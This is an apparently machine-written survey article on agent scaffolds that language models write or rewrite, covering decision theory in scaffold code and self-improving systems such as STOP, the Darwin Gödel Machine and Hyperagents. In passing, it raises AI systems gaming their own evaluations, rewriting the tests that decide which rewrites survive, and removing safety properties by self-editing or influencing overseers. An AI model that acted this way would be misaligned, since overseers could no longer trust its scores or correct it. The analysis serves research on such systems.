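# Agent scaffolds written or rewritten by the language models they wrap

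## Scaffolds, decision rules and reflective stability

A language-model agent consists of a large language model and a program around it, called the scaffold. The model takes in text and returns text. The scaffold sends the prompts, runs the tools that the model's replies call for, stores what has happened so far and ends the run. Coding agents such as Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor Agent are built this way. Human engineers write most scaffolds, but in some newer systems the model writes the scaffold or rewrites one that engineers started. In those systems, the model may also write the rule by which the agent chooses its actions.

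*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair (θ, Σ). θ is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and Σ is the scaffold, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. If the model is frozen, meaning its weights no longer change, generation t of the agent is (θ, Σₜ), and generations differ only in their scaffolds.

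Many papers call a scaffold a "harness". *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes a usage that distinguishes the two, in which the scaffold is what engineers assemble before the model runs (the system prompt, the tool definitions, a registry of subagents) and the harness is the runtime that executes it. The paper then drops the distinction because a running harness keeps reassembling the scaffold's contents. The distinction is even less clear for programs that rewrite themselves, so one word is enough for the whole layer.

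*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists what a scaffold controls, including what the model sees, which tools it may call, where state is stored, when checks run and when the agent may stop. A new version of the scaffold can therefore change an agent's behaviour substantially without any change to the model's weights, as *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out for coding agents. Scaffold code also changes much faster than models are retrained.

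*SIA* (2026) defines the scaffold as every part of the agent that is "fixed code rather than model output". This definition fits agents whose scaffolds were written by engineers, but it fails when the model writes the scaffold, because the scaffold is then both code and model output. We can then no longer assume that a human designer chose a rule just because it appears in the code.

### A scaffold in ten lines

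The example scaffold below gets options, probabilities and payoffs from a frozen model, then carries out the option with the highest expected utility (the probability-weighted average payoff). The function `ask` sends a prompt to the model and reads the answer as data.

```
 1  def step(task, history):
 2      options = ask("Which actions are open to you?", task, history)
 3      states  = ask("Which facts could change how they turn out?", task, history)
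 4      for a in options:
 5          for s in states:
 6              p[a,s] = ask("If you do {a}, how probable is {s}?")
 7              u[a,s] = ask("What is {a} worth when {s} holds?")
 8          EU[a] = sum of p[a,s] * u[a,s] over all s
 9      best = the option with the highest EU
10      execute(best)
```

The code fixes the form of the rule: multiply, add, compare, execute the winner. The model supplies everything that goes into the form. An option that the model leaves out at line 2 cannot win at line 9, however good it is, and a model that returns 0.9 where the truth is 0.5 can reverse the decision without touching the code. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, draws nearly the same line within an agent, using one variable, D, for the decision theory the agent follows and another, M, for the agent's subjective model of the world. In the ten-line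 scaffold D is mostly in the code and M comes from the weights. ("Mostly", because line 6 turns out to be awkward.)

*DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a scaffold that uses a language model's judgments to choose between actions, such as which crop a farmer should plant. The user lists the actions. The model names some unknown factors that bear on the goal, gives a few plausible values for each, and rates every value on a six-step verbal scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The code converts these ratings into numbers, scales them into probabilities and treats the factors as independent. The model then ranks small batches of action-and-state pairs, and the code gets utilities from the rankings by fitting a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise preferences into scores. Finally, the code picks the highest-scoring action (an argmax), so the model never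 outputs a decision itself. On agriculture and finance tasks, the method raised accuracy by up to 40% over competing ways of prompting the same kinds of model.

The model can also make the final choice. *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (2026) describes a system whose prompt lists each candidate action with its expected outcome values and the two most probable responses to it, with their probabilities. The model then returns the identifier of one candidate, and the code rejects any identifier that is not on the list. The code determines which actions are available, but whatever rule selects among them is in the model's weights. An editor could turn the ten-line scaffold into this kind of agent by changing only line 9, replacing the comparison with one more call to `ask`. That edit would be easy to overlook in a long file.

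### Newcomb's problem

The instruction to choose the action with the highest expected utility is incomplete, as philosophers learned from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent box A that holds $1,000 and an opaque box B, and may take both or only box B. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted that the agent would take only box B, and left box B empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. The contents can no longer change.

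| | Forecast: only B | Forecast: both |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either column. Yet people who take only box B nearly always leave rich, while those who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.

Most of the blanks in the ten-line scaffold are easy to fill in. The options are "only B" and "both", the states are "B is full" and "B is empty", and the payoffs are in the table. That leaves the probabilities at line 6, on which the theories disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* writes the missing term as P(S if A), the probability of a state S if one performs an act A, and explains that "if" has two readings.

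Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads it as ordinary conditional probability: how probable is the state, given that the agent performs the act? In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use, the predictor is right 99% of the time, so the sums are

```
only B:  0.99 * $1,000,000 + 0.01 * $0      = $990,000
both:    0.01 * $1,001,000 + 0.99 * $1,000  = $11,000
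```

and the EDT agent takes only box B. The 99% is more than the argument needs. With these payoffs one-boxing comes out ahead for any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act only by what it causes. The choice cannot change what is already in box B, so the probability that B is full is the same number p whichever option the agent takes. Taking only B is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth more for every p, so the CDT agent does that. In Sjölander's notation, EDT picks the act a that maximises E(U | A = a), the average utility among agents who in fact do a, while CDT picks the act that maximises E(U(a)), the average utility if an outside intervention set everyone's act to a.

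Causal decision theorists know that their agents end up poorer in Newcomb's problem, but they usually reply that the problem rewards irrationality. Some add, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand even though one-boxing itself remains irrational. Causal decision theorists also offer a counterexample to EDT. Suppose a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and, nearly always, a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The standard EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, and so loses a pleasure without lowering its risk of cancer.

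Yudkowsky and Soares, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed functional decision theory (FDT) to get both cases right. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and considers which output would have the best results everywhere the function runs. A good predictor has in effect already computed the same function, just as two calculators give the same answer to 6288 + 1048. If the function's output were "both", the forecast would almost certainly have been "both" too. The expected payoffs are therefore again $990,000 for taking only box B and $11,000 for taking both, so the FDT agent takes only box B. The lesion does not compute the agent's decision function, so in that case the agent smokes.

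FDT's inventors acknowledge that the theory has a large gap, because there is no agreed method for working out what else in the world would be different if a function's output were different. Levinstein and Soares defended FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020). But *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* reports that academic decision theorists have mostly not taken FDT seriously, while many in the rationality community, a largely online group with a long interest in AI, take it very seriously.

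These problems can arise for software agents because a scaffold and a frozen model are both files, and anybody who has both can run the agent on a given input before the agent encounters it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives the example of an agent whose programmers can predict it 90% of the time, which is far above the accuracy that Newcomb's problem requires. Two instances of one agent face a problem with the same structure when each must decide whether to cooperate with the other, since each instance's choice is excellent evidence about the other's but does not affect it.

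### The line that decides between the theories

The three theories share the multiplication, the sum and the argmax in lines 8 to 10. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* makes the general point that almost all decision theories accept expected utility but differ over how to calculate the expectation. In the scaffold, that difference is in line 6, and changing the theory means changing the wording of one prompt.

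```
6 (EDT)  "You learn that you did {a}. How probable is {s}?"
6 (CDT)  "Something outside you sets your action to {a}, and only the effects
          of {a} change. How probable is {s}?"
6 (FDT)  "This program outputs {a} wherever anyone runs or predicts it.
          How probable is {s}?"
```

The original line 6 had only "If you do {a}", which is ambiguous in English. A designer who writes it has not chosen a decision theory, so the choice depends on how the model interprets "if". There is a precedent for getting a decision theory by accident. According to *Causal decision theories*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, EDT can be seen as the result of writing down expected utility in the most obvious way.

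Even careful wording gives the designer less control than it seems to, because line 6 is only a request, which the model may not follow. If the model receives the causal prompt and replies 0.99 for "only B" and 0.01 for "both", it has returned evidential numbers, and line 8 will process them anyway. The scaffold would then take one box despite being causal on paper. The evidential prompt has a different problem. Soares and Fallenstein note that for a deterministic agent every act except the one it will perform has probability zero, and a probability conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined. The model will still return a number, but it is hard to say what that number is a probability of.

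A designer can enforce the causal reading through the program's structure by moving the probability request above line 4, so that the model estimates each state's probability once and the code reuses that estimate for every option. Taking both boxes then comes out exactly $1,000 ahead for any p, so no reply from the model can make the scaffold one-box. DeLLMa already has this structure, because its forecasts depend on the context the user supplies and not on the action under consideration. It would therefore take both boxes if given Newcomb's problem with "full" and "empty" as the states.

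This fix uses a single forecast for every option, which is safe only when the agent cannot influence the states, as with the weather (roughly the farmer's situation). In the encyclopedia's example, a student is deciding whether to study. If the states are "pass" and "fail" and their probabilities are the same for both options, studying is wasted effort in either state, so the program recommends not studying. David Lewis's version of CDT avoids this problem by making each state a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does, for instance "I pass if I study and fail if I don't". The same probabilities can then be used for every option. In the scaffold, this would mean rewriting line 3 as well and trusting the model to produce hypotheses of the right kind.

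The designer's decision theory is encoded in the arithmetic, the wording of a prompt and whether a line of code is inside or outside a loop. An edit to any of these can change it, even one made for speed. For example, asking for each probability once instead of once per option saves calls to the model, but it makes an evidential scaffold two-box in Newcomb's problem.

### Who edits the code, and which edits last

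The ten lines choose actions. They do not change themselves. For that the system needs an outer loop, of which this is about the simplest version:

```
11  archive = [source code of step]
12  repeat:
13      parent = the version in archive with the best score
14      child  = ask("Here is a program and a log of its runs. Improve it.", parent, log)
15      if score(child) > score(parent): add child to archive
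```

The whole program now has three parts that people tend to lump together as "the agent deciding". The action rule is the part of the scaffold that picks one option among the candidates. In this program, it is the comparison at line 9 and the sums it uses, and line 6 determines what sort of rule it is. The editor, at line 14, is the model-driven process that proposes and makes changes to the scaffold. The retention rule, at lines 13 and 15, determines which versions the system keeps and which one it builds on next. The archive is the stored collection of earlier versions, and `score` runs a version on a set of test tasks and counts its successes.

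Ren and colleagues treat the last two parts, generating modifications and choosing which to keep, as separate design problems. Systems with similar editors can have very different retention rules. A rule may be partly random, may reward novelty or low cost as well as success, and can keep more than one modification. Ren and colleagues' own system uses no task scores inside the loop.

The selection logic consists of the action rule and the retention rule as the designer first wrote them. Whether the model can change it depends on the editable boundary, which separates the components a system can rewrite from those that stay fixed. In the example, line 14 passes the model only the source of `step`, so the action rule is inside the boundary and the retention rule is outside it. If lines 11 to 15 were in the file that line 14 passes to the model, the model could also rewrite the test that determines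 which of its rewrites are kept.

The two rules maximise different quantities. Line 9 compares estimates of what would happen, while line 15 compares records of what did happen and ignores how a version reached its choices. Yudkowsky and Soares show that EDT, CDT and FDT recommend the same act whenever everything correlated with the act is an effect of it. Ordinary programming tasks are plausibly like that, so a child that switches line 6 from one theory to another should score about the same as its parent. Line 15 would then keep the switch only if it came with another edit that raised the score. If the test tasks included a predictor who could read the code, versions that take one box would average $990,000 and versions that take both $11,000, so line 15 would favour one-boxers even if a convinced causal decision theorist had written line 6.

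### Reflective stability

Now suppose that one of the options at line 2 is "replace line 6 with a different line 6". The scaffold can evaluate this like any other option, and line 9 will choose it if it has the highest expected utility. Choosing a decision procedure is then itself a decision problem, and one can ask which procedure any given rule would choose.

A decision rule is reflectively stable if an agent that follows it would keep it even when able to replace it. The Alignment Forum entry *reflective stability* applies this idea to any feature of an agent's thinking. A feature is stable if the agent, given the chance to modify its code or build a successor, would build only successors that think the same way in that respect. The entry's standard example is an agent that wants only paperclips. It has no reason to build a successor that wants something else, because doing so would result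 in fewer paperclips.

Reflective stability is easy to confuse with a weaker property, reflective consistency. The Alignment Forum calls a decision rule reflectively consistent if an agent that follows it can accept a successor like itself, and reflectively stable if the agent would accept no other kind. If line 9 instead executed the first option whose expected utility passes some threshold, the agent would be a satisficer. It would approve a copy of itself as its replacement, provided the copy could be expected to pass the threshold, but it might equally approve a maximiser, which would also pass, so its rule is consistent but not stable. CDT has neither property in general, since a CDT agent that expects to meet predictors or copies of itself would rewrite its own rule.

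Reflective stability is of practical as well as philosophical interest. Demski argues in *Understanding Trust* that designers who give a highly capable system a safety property must also ensure that the system has no motive to remove that property later, whether by editing itself or by influencing the people in charge of it.

The theory concerns an agent that uses its current decision rule to decide whether to keep that rule, but the outer loop in the fifteen lines above does not work this way. The edit comes from line 14, where the model responds to a request for improvements, and the proposal never passes through the comparison at line 9. A stable action rule could therefore disappear because the model found a tidier way to write the function, while an unstable one could last for a hundred generations because no edit touched it. How well the theory applies to real systems depends on how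 far the model, acting as editor, reasons from the rule it is editing.

Does the designer's selection logic survive when the model can rewrite it? And does it still matter that the rule is in code rather than in weights if the same model supplies the numbers, makes the edits and perhaps writes the rule?

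## How a model comes to write the scaffold around it

Researchers tried to build self-improving programs long before language models existed, but those programs had to search vast spaces of low-level code or network weights. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, argue that language models made this search easier because natural language gives them a much smaller space of workable changes. They add that a change to the scaffold is usually easier to reverse than a change to the weights.

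Most of these systems run some version of the outer loop in lines 11 to 15. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) writes it in a general form, where A is the archive, f a program and s its score:

```
context = φ(A)               choose what the model sees of the archive
f_t     ~ Π( · | context)    the model writes a new program
s_t     = eval(f_t)          the program runs on test tasks
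A       = A + (f_t, s_t)     program and score go into the archive
```

Π is the editor. φ is part of the retention rule because it determines which earlier versions the next one can build on. The four designs below differ mainly in how much of this loop the model can rewrite.

### A fixed designer that writes new agents

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) named the field and introduced a simple algorithm, Meta Agent Search, in which one model, the meta agent, designs scaffolds for another. The researchers wrote a framework of under 100 lines that handles calls to the model and formats prompts. The meta agent writes only one function, `forward`, which takes a task and returns an answer. It decides everything that happens between the task and the answer, including the action rule.

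The archive starts with a few agents that people designed, such as chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to reason step by step before answering. In each round, the meta agent reads the archive with its scores, describes an idea for a new agent and writes the code. It then reviews its design twice to check that the agent is new and correct. The new agent runs on a set of validation tasks, and if it crashes, the meta agent has up to five attempts to repair it. The new agent then enters the archive with its score, even if the score is low.

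Line 15 of the example scaffold was stricter, since it kept a child only if the child beat its parent. Hu and colleagues keep every agent because a weak one may contain an idea that becomes useful later. Their best agent for ARC, a set of puzzles about transforming coloured grids, collects several kinds of feedback on each candidate solution before refining it. The parts of that mechanism had appeared separately in rounds 5, 11 and 12 without raising the score much. The meta agent also wrote the agent's action rule, which ranks candidate programs by how many of the puzzle's worked examples they get right, then gives the top three to one more model call that writes the final answer.

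The meta agent ran on GPT-4, but the agents it designed ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5, so the model was writing scaffolds for a weaker model and not for itself. After 30 rounds, the best agent scored 53.4% on grade-school math problems in several languages, while the best of seven hand-designed agents scored 39.0%, also using GPT-3.5. On graduate-level science questions the scores were 34.6% and 31.6%, a difference about the size of the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer many of the science questions, which no scaffold could supply.

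These models are long out of date, but the comparison between scaffolds on the same model is still informative, and so is the comparison between starting archives. When the search started with an empty archive instead of with human designs, it did slightly worse on reading, science and general knowledge but much better on mathematics, at 67.5%. Hu and colleagues think the human designs may have narrowed the search. Chance could also explain the difference, because the reported margins of error are about the size expected from sampling the test questions alone and don't seem to include variation between searches.

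The designer has more agents to read in round 30 than in round 1, but its model, instructions and two rounds of review stay the same. The test tasks and the rule for the archive are also fixed. Hu and colleagues point out that the designer, which they call the meta agent, is also an agent, so the same method could in principle improve it. They leave this to future work.

### An improver applied to itself

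A smaller system had already done this a year earlier. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* by Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), the scaffold is a single program called an improver. A task is a pair (u, s), where s is a solution, such as a piece of code, and u is a utility function that scores solutions. The improver I takes the task and a language model L and returns a new solution:

```
s' = I(u, s, L)        with u(s') higher than u(s), if all goes well
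```

People wrote the seed improver, I₀. It asks the model for several improved versions of s and returns the one with the highest utility:

```
x_1, ..., x_k  ~  L(prompt with s and a description of u)
I_0(u, s, L)   =  the x_i with the highest u(x_i)
```

An improver is also a piece of code, so it can be the solution in a task of its own. That requires a utility function for improvers. STOP uses the meta-utility û, the average utility of the solutions that an improver produces on a set D of ordinary tasks:

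```
û(I) = (1/|D|) · Σ u( I(u, s, L) )       summing over every (u, s) in D
```

The recursion then takes one line:

```
I_t = I_{t-1}( û, I_{t-1}, L )           for t = 1, ..., T
```

I_{t-1} appears twice on the right because it is both the program that makes the improvements and the text it improves. In round 1, the seed improver receives its own source code as the solution and û as the utility. It prompts the model for several rewritten improvers, and û scores each one by running it on the tasks in D and averaging the results. The best one becomes I₁, which rewrites itself in the next round. The prompt includes the improver's code and a general description of û but not the tasks in D, so the model can't tailor the improver to them directly.

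On an ordinary task, the seed improver's final comparison picks one candidate solution, so it is an action rule. When the improver is working on itself, the same comparison picks the next improver, so it is also the retention rule. The model can rewrite this comparison along with the rest of the improver. If a rewrite damages it, the damaged version still picks the next improver, and nothing outside the improver checks that I_t is better than I_{t-1}.

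Zelikman and colleagues tested STOP on a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A program is given strings of ten bits, each labeled by whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. A few labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the labels of new strings. Average performance on unseen instances rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4, but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only three of 25 GPT-3.5 runs improved by 3% or more.

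An improver can work on other programs but fail on its own code, as one of GPT-3.5's failures shows. GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed improvers that had a small chance, on each line, of replacing random strings in the code. This did little harm to the short puzzle solutions, so the improver could still score acceptably, but it broke the improver's own longer code. Zelikman and colleagues accept that û measures an improver's ability to improve other programs, which may differ from its ability to improve itself.

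An improver that STOP had developed on the parity puzzle also worked on other problems. On random 3-SAT problems, which involve finding true and false values that satisfy a logical formula, it raised the score to 75.1%, compared with 21.2% for the seed improver. It also beat the seed on four other kinds of problem, though in one case by only 1.5 percentage points. The researchers had picked one of the better improvers for this test, so the results are better evidence of what STOP could produce than of what it usually produced.

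### An agent that edits its own repository

While STOP rewrites one function, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) rewrites a coding agent's whole code repository. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial, but the DGM runs tests instead of requiring a proof.

The starting agent is a frozen model with two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. It is scored on two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real issues from Python projects, and Polyglot, which has programming exercises in six languages. Changing its own repository is the same sort of work as solving these tasks, so the designers assume that an agent that improves on the benchmarks will also get better at editing itself.

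Each iteration has five steps:

1. The system samples a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that it failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a software issue.
3. The parent resolves that issue in its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks, and more if it does well enough.
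5. The child joins the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase.

The parent does not choose which issue it receives. The prompt for o1 also includes the benchmark's hidden tests for the failed task, which the agent never sees while attempting it. An edit could in principle contain the answers, but Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this in the logs or the modified code.

The DGM ran for 80 iterations and produced one new agent in each. On SWE-bench, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model throughout. The best human-designed open-source agent at the time scored 51.0% on the same tasks with the same model. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the DGM's score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. For that benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited the scaffold, but the resulting agents ran on OpenAI's o3-mini.

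Many of the edits changed the agent's tools. The starting agent could only view or overwrite a whole file, while its descendants could view a range of lines and replace a single string. Other edits changed how the agent arrived at an answer. One added a check that rejects a patch if it is empty or changes only test files, and later agents made several attempts at a task and used another model call to choose among them. The starting agent had neither the check nor the selection step. The DGM added them in its search for a higher score, without any instruction to change how the agent makes decisions.

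Zhang and colleagues also ran two ablations, or reduced versions of the system. In one, the starting agent makes every edit, so the editor never benefits from earlier improvements. In the other, the system keeps no archive and always edits its latest working version. The Polyglot scores below are for the subset of tasks used during the search, on which the full DGM reached 38.0%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
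|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

With a fixed editor, the system gained 19 percentage points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full DGM. Without an archive, it gained three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. Keeping old versions therefore mattered more than letting the editor improve. A likely reason is that rewrites often fail. Only 51.3% of the agents that the full DGM generated on SWE-bench could still edit code, and the share was 32.5% in both ablations. A system that always builds on its latest version cannot return to an earlier one after an edit that leaves the agent working but worse.

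The self-improving editor's 11-point advantage on SWE-bench is less certain because spending was not equal. The full run cost about $22,000 and each ablation about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full DGM three times on Polyglot and got similar scores each time, averaging 40.7%, so the result there is unlikely to be a fluke.

The researchers also moved the finished scaffolds to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent from the SWE-bench run scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The agent from the Polyglot run, which the DGM had tested only with o3-mini, scored 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, barely above the starting agent's 32.0%, and its gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was just as small. Zhang and colleagues take both results as evidence that the improvements are general, but the Polyglot figures suggest that a scaffold can be fitted to the weaknesses of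 one model.

### An editing procedure that is itself editable

In the DGM, the model cannot change the step in which o1 decides what to work on. That step is also written for coding. The DGM's central assumption, that an agent that gets better at its task also gets better at editing its own code, would fail if the task were writing poetry. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by moving the whole editing procedure into the program that the model can edit.

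A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent solves the tasks, and the meta agent modifies the program, including the meta agent's own code. Both start out very simple. The first task agent makes one call to the model and returns the reply. The first meta agent has a shell, a file editor and a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the codebase. It also receives the location of earlier evaluation results and the number of iterations left.

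The main algorithm is short:

```
s0 = evaluate(a0, tasks)
archive = {(a0, s0)}
for t = 1 to T:
    parents = select_parents(archive)
    for each a in parents:
        a' = a.modify(a, archive)
        s' = evaluate(a', tasks)
        if is_valid(a'):
            add (a', s') to archive
return archive
```

The important line is the one with `modify`. The program before the dot does the editing, and the program in the brackets is the one it edits. The same line can describe the DGM and the version with a fixed editor:

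```
Hyperagents     a' = a.modify(a, archive)
DGM             a' = a.modify(a, instruction)    a fixed step writes the instruction
Fixed editor    a' = a0.modify(a, archive)       the first agent makes every edit
```

An appendix to the paper sets out the editable boundary. In both the task agent and the meta agent, the model may change:

- prompts and the code that reads the model's replies
- tools, memory and logging
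- error handling and control flow
- the number and arrangement of model calls and retries

The evaluator, task data, underlying model, number of iterations and selection of parents are fixed, and each iteration has a time limit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they fixed these parts for safety, to prevent the system from gaming its evaluation, and to keep runs comparable. They made parent selection editable only in a separate, preliminary experiment.

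The hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, about as much as the DGM had, although nobody had designed their editing procedure for coding. The researchers then ran the system on two other tasks at once. It had to predict whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper, and to write reward functions, which tell a learning algorithm what to aim for, so that a simulated four-legged robot would learn a movement. The table gives median scores on held-out tasks over five runs of 100 iterations each.

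| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM that people adapted to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates how much the agent improved. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that used the right format and guessed at random would score about 0.5. The hyperagents did not beat the adapted DGM by a statistically significant margin on either task, but they matched it without anyone having to write new instructions for each task.

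A further experiment gives better evidence that the meta agents themselves improved. The researchers froze meta agents from the runs on paper review and robot rewards, then had them write agents for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Starting from the original task agent, these meta agents produced graders with a median score of 0.620 in 50 iterations, compared with 0.0 for the original meta agent in the same number of iterations. When the researchers transferred only the task agent and kept the original meta agent, the gain was just 0.100. Most of the improvement that carried over to the new task therefore came from how the meta agents edited task agents.

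The advantage largely disappeared with more iterations. After 200 iterations in which the meta agent could keep changing, hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.610 and those with a transferred start reached 0.640, but the difference was not statistically significant. The learned editing procedure gave the system a head start, but the experiment doesn't show that it raised the final level. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

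Among other things, the meta agents had written a tracker for scores across generations and a memory for their conclusions and plans. In one memory entry, the meta agent wrote that generation 55 was the most accurate paper reviewer but too harsh, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine the two. The fixed rule for selecting parents still determines which program does the editing, but it has less influence because a meta agent that can read the whole archive can also borrow from versions the rule did not select.

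### Where each design draws the editable boundary

| | Meta Agent Search | STOP | DGM | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action rule | Editable | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure that decides what to change | Fixed | Editable | Fixed | Editable |
| Procedure that makes the change | Fixed | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| Which new versions survive | Fixed: all of them | Editable: the improver picks its successor | Fixed: those that can still edit code | Fixed: those that pass a validity check |
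| Which version comes next for editing | No single parent: the designer reads the archive | Fixed: always the latest | Fixed: weighted sampling | Fixed: weighted sampling |
| Test tasks and scoring | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Model weights | Frozen | Frozen | Frozen | Frozen |

The action rule is editable in all four designs, including the most restrictive, so none of these boundaries protects a rule that a designer wants to keep. Only the tests can block a change, and, like line 15, they do not evaluate how the agent decides.

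The code that the model may rewrite grows from `forward` to an entire repository with its own editor, but the model's control over the retention rule, which chooses the next version, does not grow with it. STOP, the oldest and smallest of the four, is the only one whose standard design lets the model rewrite that rule. The DGM and Hyperagents let the model edit far more code, but not the retention rule in their standard designs.

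### Model-written scaffolds in practice

In these experiments, a program decides whether to adopt a change. In everyday software development, a person can make that decision. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, describe both cases with the same rule, in which an update procedure U proposes a new version of the agent from a record of its work and the feedback on it:

```
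candidate   =  U(agent_t, record of the work, feedback)
agent_{t+1} =  candidate    if accepted
               agent_t      otherwise
```

The rule does not specify who accepts the candidate. Zhou and colleagues found that emerging coding products tend to use editable scaffolds and components that people can inspect, such as stored memories and skills. Ouroboros, one of the systems they review, takes in reviewed code changes and feedback about weaknesses in the agent's core. Another, Behavioral Rules, turns code-review comments that developers have accepted into standing instructions for the agent, then tracks whether the same errors come back.

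Methods in the wider research literature still rarely use human judgment. Of the 108 that Zhou and colleagues classified, 99 used the results of running code to construct or select their updates, and five used human judgments.

Human approval protects the selection logic only if the reviewer recognises that an edit changes it. In the ten-line scaffold, a small edit to line 6 or line 9 can change the action rule, and a reviewer checking that the code works and the tests pass could approve the edit as routine maintenance.

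Some agents change their scaffolds in the middle of a task, when there may be no time for review. Live-SWE-agent writes new tools while it is resolving a software issue, can use them moments later, and revises them in response to command output and test results. The model is then the editor and, by continuing to use a tool, in effect applies the retention rule as well. According to Zhou and colleagues, an agent that adopts a change early can use fresh feedback but may be relying on incomplete evidence, while waiting allows broader testing but delays the benefit.

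Even when the task succeeds, it is hard to tell whether the change to the scaffold helped. Passing tests show that the agent's patch works under the conditions tested, but the agent might have produced the same patch without the new tool. Zhou and colleagues recommend checking for improvement by running the updated agent and a frozen copy of the old one on held-out tasks under the same conditions. They found that most evaluations still mainly measure whether the agent solved each individual task.

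## The decision rules that models write, and whether they match the models' own choices

The DGM and Hyperagents papers print the edits that produced their best agents, including the action rules that models wrote. Some of these rules have the agent generate several answers and discard the bad ones, and others are checklists for reaching a verdict.

### Choosing among patches

The DGM's best SWE-bench agent acquired its action rule over three edits. The starting agent made one attempt at a task and submitted the result. After the first edit, the agent had up to three tries and submitted the first patch that changed at least one source file. Because it never compared patches, this agent was a satisficer, with a low threshold.

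The second edit had the agent collect up to three valid patches and run regression tests on each. A model call then read the patches and the test reports and picked one. The third edit gave the code the first say. The code now compares the test scores and calls the model only to break a tie:

```
repeat up to 3 times:
    reset the repository to its original state
    patch = ask(task, earlier patches and their scores)
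    if patch changes a source file:
        score[patch] = result of the regression tests
best = the patch with the highest score
if several patches tie:
    best = ask("Which of these is best?", the tied patches)
apply best
```

In one lineage, the rule changed from accepting an option that was good enough to letting the model choose freely, and then to picking the highest-scoring option. The models had something to build on, because the initial code that Zhang and colleagues wrote already imported one helper function that scores a test report and another that breaks ties.

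The argmax also settles fewer choices than it seems to, because ties for first place go back to the model. Such ties are probably common, since regression tests check that a patch has not broken anything that used to work, and a patch that leaves the bug in place can pass them all.

The best Polyglot agent instead makes up to three attempts and stops as soon as one passes the tests it runs. If none passes, it submits the last attempt, even when an earlier one passed more tests. The same loop and the same editing model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had therefore produced a satisficer on Polyglot and something close to a maximiser on the other benchmark. Both scored well, so the retention rule did not favour either.

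### Accepting and rejecting papers

In the Hyperagents task of predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, the action rule is mostly in the prompt, and the editor (Claude Sonnet 4.5) rewrote it several times on the way to the best reviewer:

1. An early version listed five things to evaluate, such as novelty and clarity, and left the decision open.
2. The next described a "rigorous and critical" reviewer, added a list of red flags and made rejection the default.
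3. The next split the work into two stages. The reviewer first listed weaknesses, then rejected any paper with one critical flaw or at least two significant weaknesses.
4. The last replaced those thresholds with seven criteria that a paper must meet in full and eight grounds for rejection, any one of which could be enough. In doubt, the reviewer was to reject.

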